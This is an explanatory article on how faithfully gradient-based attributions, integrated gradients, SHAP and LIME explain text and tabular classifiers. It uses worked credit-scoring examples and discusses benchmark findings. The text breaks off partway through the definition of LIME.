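# How faithful are gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME as explanations of text and tabular classifiers?

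## What do these methods explain, and when is an explanation faithful?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, for example loan applicants into likely and unlikely defaulters, or product reviews into positive and negative ones. Developers train it on examples with known answers instead of writing the sorting rules by hand. If the model is a neural network, the result is a long chain of arithmetic that no one can read as a set of reasons. A bank may therefore know that its model rejected an applicant, and how often the model is right, without knowing which facts about the applicant mattered.

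Feature attribution is a widely used way of filling that gap. An attribution gives each input feature a score for its part in a single prediction. Gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME all produce such scores. All four are post hoc methods, which means they are applied to a model that has already been trained and leave it unchanged. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats attribution as a narrow part of explanation, which also includes explaining by similar cases, by rules, or by what would have had to be different for the prediction to change.

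### Inputs and outputs

A two-class classifier usually first computes a logit, a number that can take any value. A fixed S-shaped function converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1, and a cut-off, often 0.5, turns the probability into a class. Raising the logit from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 4 to 5 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993, so a feature can look important for the logit and negligible for the probability. Sarpong and Commey explain the logit. Most attribution methods for neural networks do too, according to Koenen and Wright (2024) in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. LIME in its original form explains the probability. The class itself is a poor target because, with a cut-off of 0.5, it stays the same when the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60.

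In a table, a feature is a column, such as age or credit limit, and each row describes one person. In a text, the features are tokens, the words and pieces of words into which software splits a sentence. A neural network can only calculate with numbers, so categories and tokens have to be converted to numbers first.

One-hot coding is the usual way to turn categories into numbers. It replaces a column with one new column for each possible entry, and each row has a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. A housing column with the entries "own", "rent" and "free" becomes three columns, and a tenant gets 0, 1, 0. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), an open-source benchmark of attribution methods, includes a version of the German Credit data in which one-hot coding increases the number of features from 20 to 60.

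A text classifier translates each token in its vocabulary into an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns during training. None of these numbers has a meaning of its own to a human reader. Words are a problem for any method that uses slopes, because a word cannot increase slightly. A common solution, used in *In-Context Explainers* (Kroeger, Ley and colleagues, 2023), is to compute a score for every number in a word's embedding, then sum and normalise these to get one score for the word. LIME avoids the embedding by treating each word as either present or absent.

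### The four methods

The gradient of a model's output is its slope with respect to each feature, measured at the input. Plain gradients, also called vanilla gradients or saliency, use these slopes as the scores. Integrated gradients combines the slopes at many points along a path from a reference input, called the baseline, to the actual input. A typical baseline is a row of zeros or a sentence of blank padding.

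*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for this input and its average prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the feature scores.

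Plain and integrated gradients need access to the inside of the model, and the model must have usable slopes. A decision tree doesn't, because its output changes in jumps. SHAP and LIME in their general forms only send the model inputs and read its outputs, so they work equally well on a random forest or on a commercial system whose owner keeps the workings secret. However, they need many queries. Agarwal and colleagues used 500 altered inputs per explanation for SHAP and 1,000 for LIME.

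### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can be wrong about the model and still persuade its readers. In the opinion paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two properties that earlier work had often treated as one: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. In their example, a judge reads a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that played no part in the prediction, which may be the worst outcome.

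An explanation that looks odd but is faithful to the model can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out test posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the explanation was very probably right about the model, and it showed that the classifier would fail on posts from other sources.

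A faithful explanation also describes what the model relies on, which can differ from what determines the outcome in the world. Agarwal and colleagues describe a case in which the correct answers depend only on features A and B, but features C and D are correlated with them. A model trained on such data may rely on C and D and still be accurate. A faithful explanation of that model names C and D, so checking it against the real causes would wrongly count it as a failure. For the same reason, a high score for age in a credit model is not evidence that age causes default.

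Jacovi and Goldberg rule out judging an explanation's faithfulness by asking people to rate it, because a person who knew what the model was doing would not need the explanation. They also rule out measuring whether users make better decisions with it. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighting has no connection with how the model reached its answers.

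Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, which may differ between models, tasks and regions of inputs, rather than as a matter of yes or no. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a critic can always find some input on which it fails. A list with one score per word fits best where the words act independently. The words in "not good" do not, so any split of the effect between them is partly arbitrary. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier set themselves a similarly limited aim. They wrote that only a complete description of a model could be completely faithful, and they designed LIME to match the model's behaviour near one input.

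### Sensitivity and contribution

Precise accounts of what the model does can answer different questions. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of two investments. After ten years, each dollar in the first has become $1.05, and each dollar in the second has become $10. An investor who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second now has $115,000.

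Which investment mattered more depends on whether the question is about the effect of an extra dollar or the source of the $115,000. An extra dollar would have added almost ten times as much to the total in the second investment as in the first, but the first supplied $105,000 of the total and the second $10,000. Both answers describe the same formula accurately, yet they rank the investments in opposite order.

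The extra-dollar question is about sensitivity, which is how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. The other is about contribution, which is how much of the output is due to a feature having its actual value rather than a reference value, here zero. As *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out, sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output. The terms vary between papers. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity scores "local" and contribution scores "global", and some authors use "attribution" only for contributions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) equates the gradient with what weather forecasters call adjoint sensitivity, the effect of small changes in the initial conditions on a later forecast.

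Plain gradients measure sensitivity, while SHAP and the standard form of integrated gradients measure contribution. These differ most where the output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the feature a score of zero, even though the feature is the only reason the output is 1. In a credit model where income helps only up to a ceiling, the gradient would likewise give income a score of zero for an applicant who earns more than that.

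A contribution also depends on the reference value. If the average client of the same adviser put $95,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second, our investor gained $5,250 more than that client from the first and $10,000 more from the second, so the order flips again. SHAP makes the same comparison with the average. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, each feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

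Koenen and Wright measured how far the two kinds of score can diverge. They trained neural networks on artificial data in which every feature added a known amount to the outcome, then compared each method's scores with the known amounts. For continuous features, the correlations for plain gradients scattered around zero. The definitions would suggest this result, because a linear effect has the same slope in every row while its contribution varies with the feature's value. For features with only two values, the correlation was strongly negative, probably because the slope depends on how the network behaves between and beyond 0 and 1, where there are no data. Integrated gradients and SHAP-type methods followed the known amounts closely.

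The same researchers then ran a different test, in which only ten of 20 features had any influence, and checked whether each method gave those ten the highest scores. On linear effects and categories, plain gradients were now almost perfect, and integrated gradients, with its single baseline, did clearly worse. The artificial data had no correlations or interactions between features, which real tables are likely to have. Still, plain gradients failed one reasonable test of faithfulness and came close to the top in another, on networks of the same kind.

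### The data

Most comparisons of the four methods use the same few public datasets. For the datasets that Agarwal and colleagues include, the table gives the sizes they list.

| Dataset | Task | Rows | Features | Feature types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Is a defendant likely to commit a violent crime if released? | 6,172 | 7 | discrete and continuous |
| German Credit | Is an applicant a good or a bad credit risk? | 1,000 | 20 (60 after one-hot coding) | discrete and continuous |
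| Default of credit card clients | Will a card holder default on a payment? | – | – | discrete and continuous |
| HELOC | Will a homeowner repay a credit line within two years? | 9,871 | 23 | continuous |
| Give Me Some Credit | Will a customer run into financial distress within two years? | 102,209 | 10 | discrete and continuous |
| Adult income | Does a person earn more than $50,000 a year? | 45,222 | 13 | discrete and continuous |
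| Yelp, IMDb and Amazon reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | – | one per word | words |
| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | – | one per word | words |

The COMPAS dataset is named after a risk-scoring tool that US courts use, and papers often call it "Recidivism". Versions differ slightly. An example from Kroeger and colleagues has six features, while OpenXAI's version has seven. The card-default data cover age, education, credit limit, past payments and several months of bills. The Yelp, IMDb and Amazon datasets contain reviews of businesses, films and products, respectively. SST-2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

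In tabular data, a slope per dollar of income cannot be compared with a slope per year of age because the units differ. Agarwal and colleagues rescale the features to a common range before training, so that each slope is relative to the feature's range. Text does not have this problem with units, but a sentence has no fixed set of columns, and there is no average sentence to use as a reference.

Gradient-based methods do very well on tabular data. Agarwal and colleagues perturbed the features that each method ranked highest and found that plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, were the most faithful on average. SHAP was less faithful. Kroeger and colleagues found a similar ranking on recidivism, credit and income data. They also tested six methods that they class as gradient-based, including integrated gradients but not plain gradients,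 on Yelp, IMDb and Amazon reviews. Most of these did about as well as a random ranking of the words, and some did worse, while LIME did much better.

The reversal could come from the switch from tables to text, from the test, or from the version of integrated gradients. The team tested explanations of tables by adding a little noise to the features, and explanations of reviews by deleting words. On the tables, both teams also ran integrated gradients without the final multiplication by the feature's distance from the baseline, which turns its scores from contributions into average slopes.

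## How do gradients and integrated gradients score a feature or a word?

### Plain gradients

The weights of a linear model are its slopes. Suppose a bank's model computes the logit for repaying a loan as 2a − b + 0.5c, where a is income, b is existing debt and c is the length of the credit history, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For every applicant, raising a by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the logit, and raising b by 0.1 subtracts 0.1. The gradient is the list of slopes, (2, −1, 0.5), so income ranks first.

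A neural network has no fixed weights of this kind, because the effect of one feature can depend on its own value and on the other features. But a small enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses this fact to explain image classifiers, approximating the class score F near a given image by a linear function, F(x) ≈ w·x + b. The list w is the plain gradient. It holds one slope per feature, the partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ, which is how fast F changes when feature i changes and everything else stays the same. Backpropagation, the procedure developers already use to train neural networks, finds all the slopes in one backward pass, whether a table has seven columns or 60.

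Simonyan and colleagues take a large slope to mean that a small change to a pixel would affect the class score a lot. This sensitivity is the right thing to measure for working out how to change an input to get a different output. Ancona and colleagues note that it can be used, for example, to make tiny changes to an image that cause a classifier to misclassify it.

Some versions of the method drop the signs. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and, for a colour pixel, which has three slopes, kept only the largest. Ancona and colleagues object that this hides the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. The sign is less useful in photographs, where the same ball can be darker or lighter than its background. Its meaning is more consistent in a credit table, where an applicant would want to know whether a high score for debt means that debt helped or hurt.

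The scores also depend on whether the slope is computed for the logit or the probability. In a two-class model, the slope of the probability p is the slope of the logit times p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. It is the same for every feature in a row, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it shrinks the scores much more for a confident prediction than for an uncertain one.

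### Saturation and noise

Researchers use the word saturation for the levelling off that hides a feature's contribution from plain gradients. The function in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat is a network with one input and one ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network computes

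f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

At x = 0 the output is 1 − 1 = 0. At x = 2, the ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, so the output is 1 and the gradient is 0.

The paper rules this out with an axiom called Sensitivity(a). If an input differs from its baseline in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The name is confusing because the scores that violate the axiom are the ones that measure sensitivity in the sense of slope. Zero is the correct slope at x = 2, so the axiom is a reasonable requirement only for scores meant to measure contribution.

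Gradients can also be noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed an image by too little for a person to notice. The classifier labelled every version correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel varied a great deal. The gradient at one exact point may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves on even slightly different inputs.

Their remedy, SmoothGrad, makes n copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages the gradients:

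SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ ∇F(x + noise).

Here ∇F is the gradient, and the noise follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation the user chooses. Smilkov and colleagues got good results with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye, which tests whether an explanation looks plausible more than whether it is faithful. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proved that SmoothGrad converges to the same scores as a simplified LIME for continuous features if both use the same noise and enough samples.

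SmoothGrad does little to fix saturation, because it averages gradients only at points near the input. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves x from 2 to below 1 in only about 2% of the copies. The slope is 1 in those copies and 0 in the rest, so the feature's score is about 0.02.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients measures slopes all the way from the baseline to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defines the score of feature i as

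IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where x is the input and x′ is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. At α = 0.5, every feature is halfway between its two values. The integral is the feature's average slope along this line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature has moved. Slope times distance gives a change in output.

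In the saturation example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the rise in the output.

A computer can't measure the slope at infinitely many points, so the software averages it over m points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

With five steps in the same example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at two of them, so the score is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps it is 0.96. The paper found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the exact score, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because that network was highly nonlinear. Software defaults are near or below the low end of that range. According to their *Integrated Gradients* documentation pages, the default is 50 steps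 in Captum, a code library for explaining neural networks, and 10 in Interpreto, a library for explaining language models.

### Completeness

The scores from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

This property, called completeness, follows from how the method adds up slopes. On each tiny step along the line, each feature changes the output by its slope times the distance it moved. Adding these changes over all features and steps gives the total change in output. Integrated gradients adds up the same changes separately for each feature, so its scores sum to that total.

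Completeness implies Sensitivity(a), because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must receive the whole difference in output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness also gives meaning to the size and sign of each score. A score of −0.5 means the method attributes a fall of 0.5 in the output to that feature. This is most useful when people use the output itself as a number, such as an insurance premium that a model sets from credit data. Completeness also provides a simple check on the number of steps. If the scores don't add up to the difference in output, there were too few steps. Captum can return the discrepancy along with the scores.

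However, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, not how it is divided among the features. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two features, min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is always smaller, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. But setting x₂ back to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x₂ was just as necessary as x₁. Raising the features one at a time gives a score of 1 to whichever is raised second, and averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.5. SHAP builds on this kind of averaging. All of these splits satisfy completeness, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the choice between scores of 1 and 0 and scores of 0.5 each somewhat subjective.

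The argument for the straight line is that it treats features symmetrically. If two features are interchangeable in the model, and their values match each other in the input and in the baseline, they should get equal scores. The paper proves that, among methods that add up slopes along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line guarantees this.

Ancona and colleagues examined a stronger property, that the scores of any group of features should add up to the change in output when the whole group is set to zero. They proved that gradient × input, integrated gradients and the other methods they studied have this property for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly. A single number per feature can't show how features work together.

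### The credit example

Now suppose the applicant has a = 0.55, b = 0.9 and c = 0.7, and the bank compares them with a reference applicant who has a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1. The logits are 0.55 for the applicant and 0.65 for the reference. In a linear model the slope is the same all along the line between the two, so each integrated gradients score is the feature's weight times the applicant's value minus the reference value. Income gets 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, debt gets −1 × 0.5 = −0.50 and credit history gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The scores sum to −0.10, the difference between the two logits, as completeness requires.

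Debt now ranks first and income last. An extra unit of income would still help this applicant more than an extra unit of any other feature, but the applicant's income is almost the same as the reference applicant's, so it explains almost none of the difference between the two applicants.

A simpler method, gradient × input, multiplies each feature's slope at the input by the feature's value. For a linear model, this gives the same scores as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and it again ranks income first.

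| Method | a (income) | b (debt) | c (credit history) | Sum | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | a |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | a |
| Gradient × input | 1.10 | −0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 | a |
| Integrated gradients, reference applicant as baseline | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.30 | −0.10 | b |
| Integrated gradients without the multiplication | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | a |

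Every row accurately describes the same simple formula. A baseline of zero is a strange choice here because it stands for someone with no income, no debt and no credit history. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that carries no signal and gives a model output near zero, such as a black image, but tabular data often has no such row. Sarpong and Commey list the average row and rows drawn from the training data as common alternatives.

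Captum uses zero if the user supplies no baseline, and what zero means depends on how the developer prepared the data. Zero is the lowest value in a column rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but the average value in a column shifted to have an average of zero.

### Multiplying by the input

Integrated gradients multiplies an average slope by a distance, the input minus the baseline, and software often lets the user leave out the distance. In Captum, the `multiply_by_inputs` setting is on by default, and turning it off returns the average slope alone. Interpreto has a similar setting, also on by default.

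Without the multiplication, the scores no longer satisfy completeness. In the saturation example the score becomes 0.5, although the output rose by 1. In the credit example the scores equal the plain gradient and add up to 1.5, although the difference between the logits is −0.10. The scores equal the plain gradient in any linear model, so integrated gradients and plain gradients get identical results in a benchmark that explains linear models with the multiplication switched off, as OpenXAI does.

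One reason to leave the multiplication out is that it always gives a score of zero to a feature whose value equals its baseline, however much the model depends on that feature. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, multiplying by the input means the explanation will never highlight the ball, even if the classifier recognised it correctly. Tables with one-hot columns have the same problem. With a baseline of zero, a tenant's score for housing can only appear in the "rent" column, because the "own" and "free" columns are zero. "Own" therefore scores zero even if the model marked the applicant down for not owning a home.

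On the other side, Smilkov and colleagues accept that the multiplication makes sense if importance means contribution to the total.

Gradient × input also multiplies by the feature's value, but it uses only the slope at the input itself, so it still fails when the model's output has saturated. Potts shows this in code with a one-feature model, where gradient × input gives the feature a score of 0 and integrated gradients gives it 1.

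How much averaging the slopes helps on a real network depends on how much they vary. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, trained networks on artificial tables with 20 features, of which five or six mattered, and compared each method's ranking of the features with the true one. The features were scaled to average about zero, so averaging the slopes was almost the only difference between gradient × input and integrated gradients with the average row as its baseline. On data with a linear rule, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.56 for integrated gradients and 0.52 for gradient × input, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. On two nonlinear tasks, the methods scored about the same, with correlations of 0.40 on one and 0.43 on the other. Integrated gradients took about 200 times as long, but still only two seconds per dataset.

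Ancona and colleagues found that gradient × input, integrated gradients and a method that removes one feature at a time were equivalent on IMDb reviews with a very shallow network. The network was close to linear, with each word adding its effect regardless of the words around it.

### From embeddings to words

A word cannot be changed by a small amount, so the gradient of a text classifier is computed with respect to the token embeddings. If a sentence has 20 tokens and each embedding has 768 numbers, the gradient has 20 × 768 = 15,360 slopes, which the method has to reduce to 20 scores, one per token.

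The simplest reduction adds up each token's slopes, keeping their signs. Taking the mean instead gives the same ranking, because every embedding has the same number of dimensions. Another reduction is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, use the sum of squares without the root, which gives the same ranking as the norm. A third multiplies each slope by the matching value in the embedding before adding up, which is gradient × input for text.

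These reductions can disagree about which word matters most. Here are two invented words with embeddings of only two numbers.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.2, 0.1) | (−0.5, −0.4) |
| Slopes | (3, −3) | (1, 1) |
| Signed sum of slopes | 0 | 2 |
| Norm of slopes | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| Slopes times embedding, summed | 0.3 | −0.9 |

The signed sum gives the first word a score of zero and the second a positive score, meaning that the second word supports the prediction. The norm gives the first word a score three times as large as the second's. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding again gives the second word the score that is larger in magnitude, but this score is negative, meaning that the word counts against the prediction.

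The norm is the steepest slope in any direction from the word's embedding, so it measures sensitivity and is never negative. The product is a straight-line estimate of how much the output changes between an embedding of all zeros and the actual word, so it measures contribution. The signed sum of plain slopes is harder to justify. It measures how the output responds when every number in the embedding rises by the same amount, and there is no reason to think that this change leads towards another word or the absence of a word.

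For integrated gradients with the multiplication, in contrast, the signed sum is the natural choice, because the contributions of the numbers in a word's embedding add up to the word's share of the difference in the model's output between the sentence and the baseline. Ferret, a library for explaining text classifiers, uses the signed sum by default. Zhang and colleagues instead square the contributions before adding them, which loses both the signs and completeness. If the multiplication is turned off, ferret still takes a signed sum, but of average slopes, which has the same weakness as a signed sum of plain slopes.

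Some words consist of several tokens, so the token scores have to be combined into one word score. Interpreto takes the mean by default and also offers the sum, the minimum and the maximum, but only the sum preserves completeness. If a word is split into three tokens that each contribute 0.2, its score is 0.6 with the sum and 0.2 with the mean.

Text has no obvious baseline either. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses embeddings of all zeros. No real sentence has such embeddings, but the paper argues that they work well because training tends to leave unimportant words with embeddings close to zero. For its baseline, ferret uses padding tokens in a sequence as long as the input, with the usual start and end markers.

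In one experiment, the paper applied integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline to a network that predicts what type of answer a question needs. As expected, "how many" had high scores when the network predicted a number. But in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", "charles" had a high score for a yes-or-no answer. The name has nothing to do with the type of answer, so the network had probably learned an accidental pattern in its training data.

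### Models built from decision trees

A decision tree sorts applicants into groups using thresholds, such as whether debt is above 0.6, and gives everyone in a group the same output. The slope is therefore zero for every feature within a group. At a threshold the output jumps, so it has no slope there. Random forests and boosted trees have the same problem because they average or add up the outputs of many trees.

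Integrated gradients doesn't work for decision trees either. Suppose a tree outputs 0 when x is below 1 and 1 otherwise. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, but the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the average slope is zero and so is the score. This violates completeness, the property that the scores add up to the change in output, because the proof of completeness applies only to outputs without jumps.

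## How do SHAP and LIME score a feature or a word?

SHAP and LIME don't need gradients, so they also work on decision trees. For the tree where integrated gradients gave x a score of zero, SHAP compares the output at x = 2 with the output at x = 0 and gives x a score of 1.

### Shapley values

With several features, the effect of adding one can depend on which others are already in place. The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper on game theory, deals with this by averaging. Start with every feature absent and add the features one at a time in random order. Each time, note how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of these changes over all possible orders:

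φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every subset S of the other features, including the empty one. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the share of all orders of adding the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in output when feature i joins S. With three features there are six orders. Feature i comes first in two of them, so the empty subset has a weight of 1/3. Each subset containing one other feature has a weight of 1/6, and the subset containing both has a weight of 1/3.

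SHAP scores add up to the output with all features present minus the output with none. This property is called local accuracy and is the same as the completeness property of integrated gradients. Lundberg and Lee added two requirements. Missingness means that an absent feature scores zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every subset as before, the feature's score must not fall. They proved that, among methods that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values meet all three requirements.

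The proof takes v(S) as given, so it does not determine what a model's output should be when a feature is absent. Sarpong and Commey consider that choice often the most consequential one in the method.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

A credit model needs a number in every column, so SHAP can't simply leave out an applicant's income. It fills the omitted columns with values from other rows, called the background sample, and averages the original model's outputs. One older approach trains a new model for every subset of features, which takes a lot of compute and means that the scores describe many models instead of one.

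Independent replacement, also called "interventional" or "marginal", fills in missing features with values from any background row, whatever the applicant's other features are. Conditional replacement uses only values that fit the features still present. If age is present and the applicant is 22, independent replacement may fill in a 30-year credit history, which conditional replacement will not do.

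The choice between independent and conditional replacement can decide whether a feature gets any score. Suppose a table has columns for annual and monthly income, and the model's output is the annual figure, rescaled. The output is 0.8 for this applicant and 0.5 on average. Under independent replacement, annual income gets the whole difference of 0.3 and monthly income gets zero. Under conditional replacement, the monthly figure determines the annual one, so whichever column is added first raises the output from 0.5 to 0.8. Averaged over the two orders, each column gets 0.15, although the model never uses monthly income.

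That is a good argument for independent replacement if you want to know what the model computes. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend it for almost all purposes, because conditional replacement confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for risk management. They object that independent replacement tests the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data, which can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features. Conditional replacement avoids such combinations but requires estimating how all the features depend on each other, which is hard. The two versions agree if the features are independent.

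Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional replacement, then assumed independent features to make the calculation practical. The most common software therefore uses independent replacement by default.

In the credit example, if the background sample averages to the reference applicant, independent replacement gives logit-scale scores of 0.10 for income, −0.50 for debt and 0.30 for credit history. These match integrated gradients with the reference applicant as baseline, because the model is linear. SHAP can also explain the probability. If the reference applicant is the only background row, the probability scores add up to about −0.02, which is the difference between the applicant's repayment probability (0.634) and the reference applicant's (0.657).

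### KernelSHAP

An exact calculation requires v(S) for all 2^M subsets: 128 for the seven features of COMPAS, more than a million for 20 features, and about 10¹⁸ for the 60 columns of German Credit after one-hot coding. Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP, which works on any model and estimates all the scores together from a limited number of subsets. It has four steps.

1. Choose subsets of the features.
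2. For each subset, keep the applicant's values for the features in it and take the remaining values from a background row. Do this for every background row, query the model each time, and average the outputs to get v(S).
3. Give each subset the weight π(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)], where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size.
4. Fit a linear model, φ₀ plus the scores of the features present, so that the weighted sum of squared differences from v(S) is as small as possible. Its coefficients are the SHAP scores.

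The weights are highest for very small and very large subsets. With ten features, a subset of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, while a subset of five has a weight of only 0.0014. Small subsets show a feature's effect almost on its own, and large ones show its effect when nearly all the other features are present. For the empty and full subsets, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. In practice, the linear model must match the classifier's output exactly in both cases, so the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs.

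The regression's coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if it includes every subset, and estimates otherwise. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, describe how KernelSHAP draws subsets at random, with higher-weight subsets more likely to be drawn. They also note that the matrix that turns outputs into scores depends only on the chosen subsets, so the software can compute it once and reuse it for every applicant.

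According to the SHAP library's documentation, the default number of evaluations for M features is 2M + 2,048, which is enough to cover every subset when there are 11 or fewer features. Since version 0.47.0, the library also keeps only ten features in the explanation by default, so at least 50 of the 60 German Credit columns get a score of zero unless the user changes the setting.

### Versions for trees, neural networks and text

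TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact Shapley values quickly. Suppose a tree splits applicants by whether their debt is above 0.6, and 70% of the training rows are below. If a subset of features includes debt, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch. If it doesn't, the algorithm follows both branches and averages the results, with weights of 70% and 30%. Doing this separately for each subset would still take exponential time. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduces a method that instead tracks the proportion of all subsets that reaches each leaf, the end point of a branch, so one pass through the tree covers them all.

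*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) shows that TreeSHAP reduces the running time from the order of TLM2^M to the order of TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree, M the number of features and D the depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each, a depth of five and 20 features, this reduces about 67 billion steps to 80,000. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced the time further, still with exact results. TreeSHAP can average over branches using the paths of the training data, which is closer to conditional replacement, or it can use independent replacement with a background sample. Sarpong and Commey warn that the two options give different scores when features are correlated.

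For neural networks, GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced this average as expected gradients. As with SHAP, the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. But the two methods can give different results, as they do for the model min(x₁, x₂), because GradientSHAP moves all features together along a straight line, while Shapley values switch them on one at a time.

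The text version of SHAP hides tokens instead of drawing on background rows. It hides them in a way that suits the model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The reference is the model's output for a text with every token hidden.

This version usually groups the tokens as well. In "The food was not good", the software might first split the sentence into "The food was" and "not good". It scores each group as a single feature, then divides that score between the smaller groups and finally the tokens inside. While it divides the score of "not good", "The food was" is either all present or all hidden, so it never has to test "food good". Game theorists call the results Owen values. According to the documentation of SHAP's partition explainer, the exact run time grows with the square of the number of features if the hierarchy of groups is balanced, so 20 tokens take hundreds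 of steps instead of a million.

If the user limits the number of evaluations, the software may stop early and give a whole group a single score. SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook describes this as reasonable for a continuous stretch of text but often undesirable for a table, where columns in the same group would share credit.

### LIME

In the general form that Ribeiro and colleagues gave LIME, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

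Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g).

Here f is the original model, z is an altered input, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which parts of the original remain in z. The weight π(z) is higher when z is closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of g.

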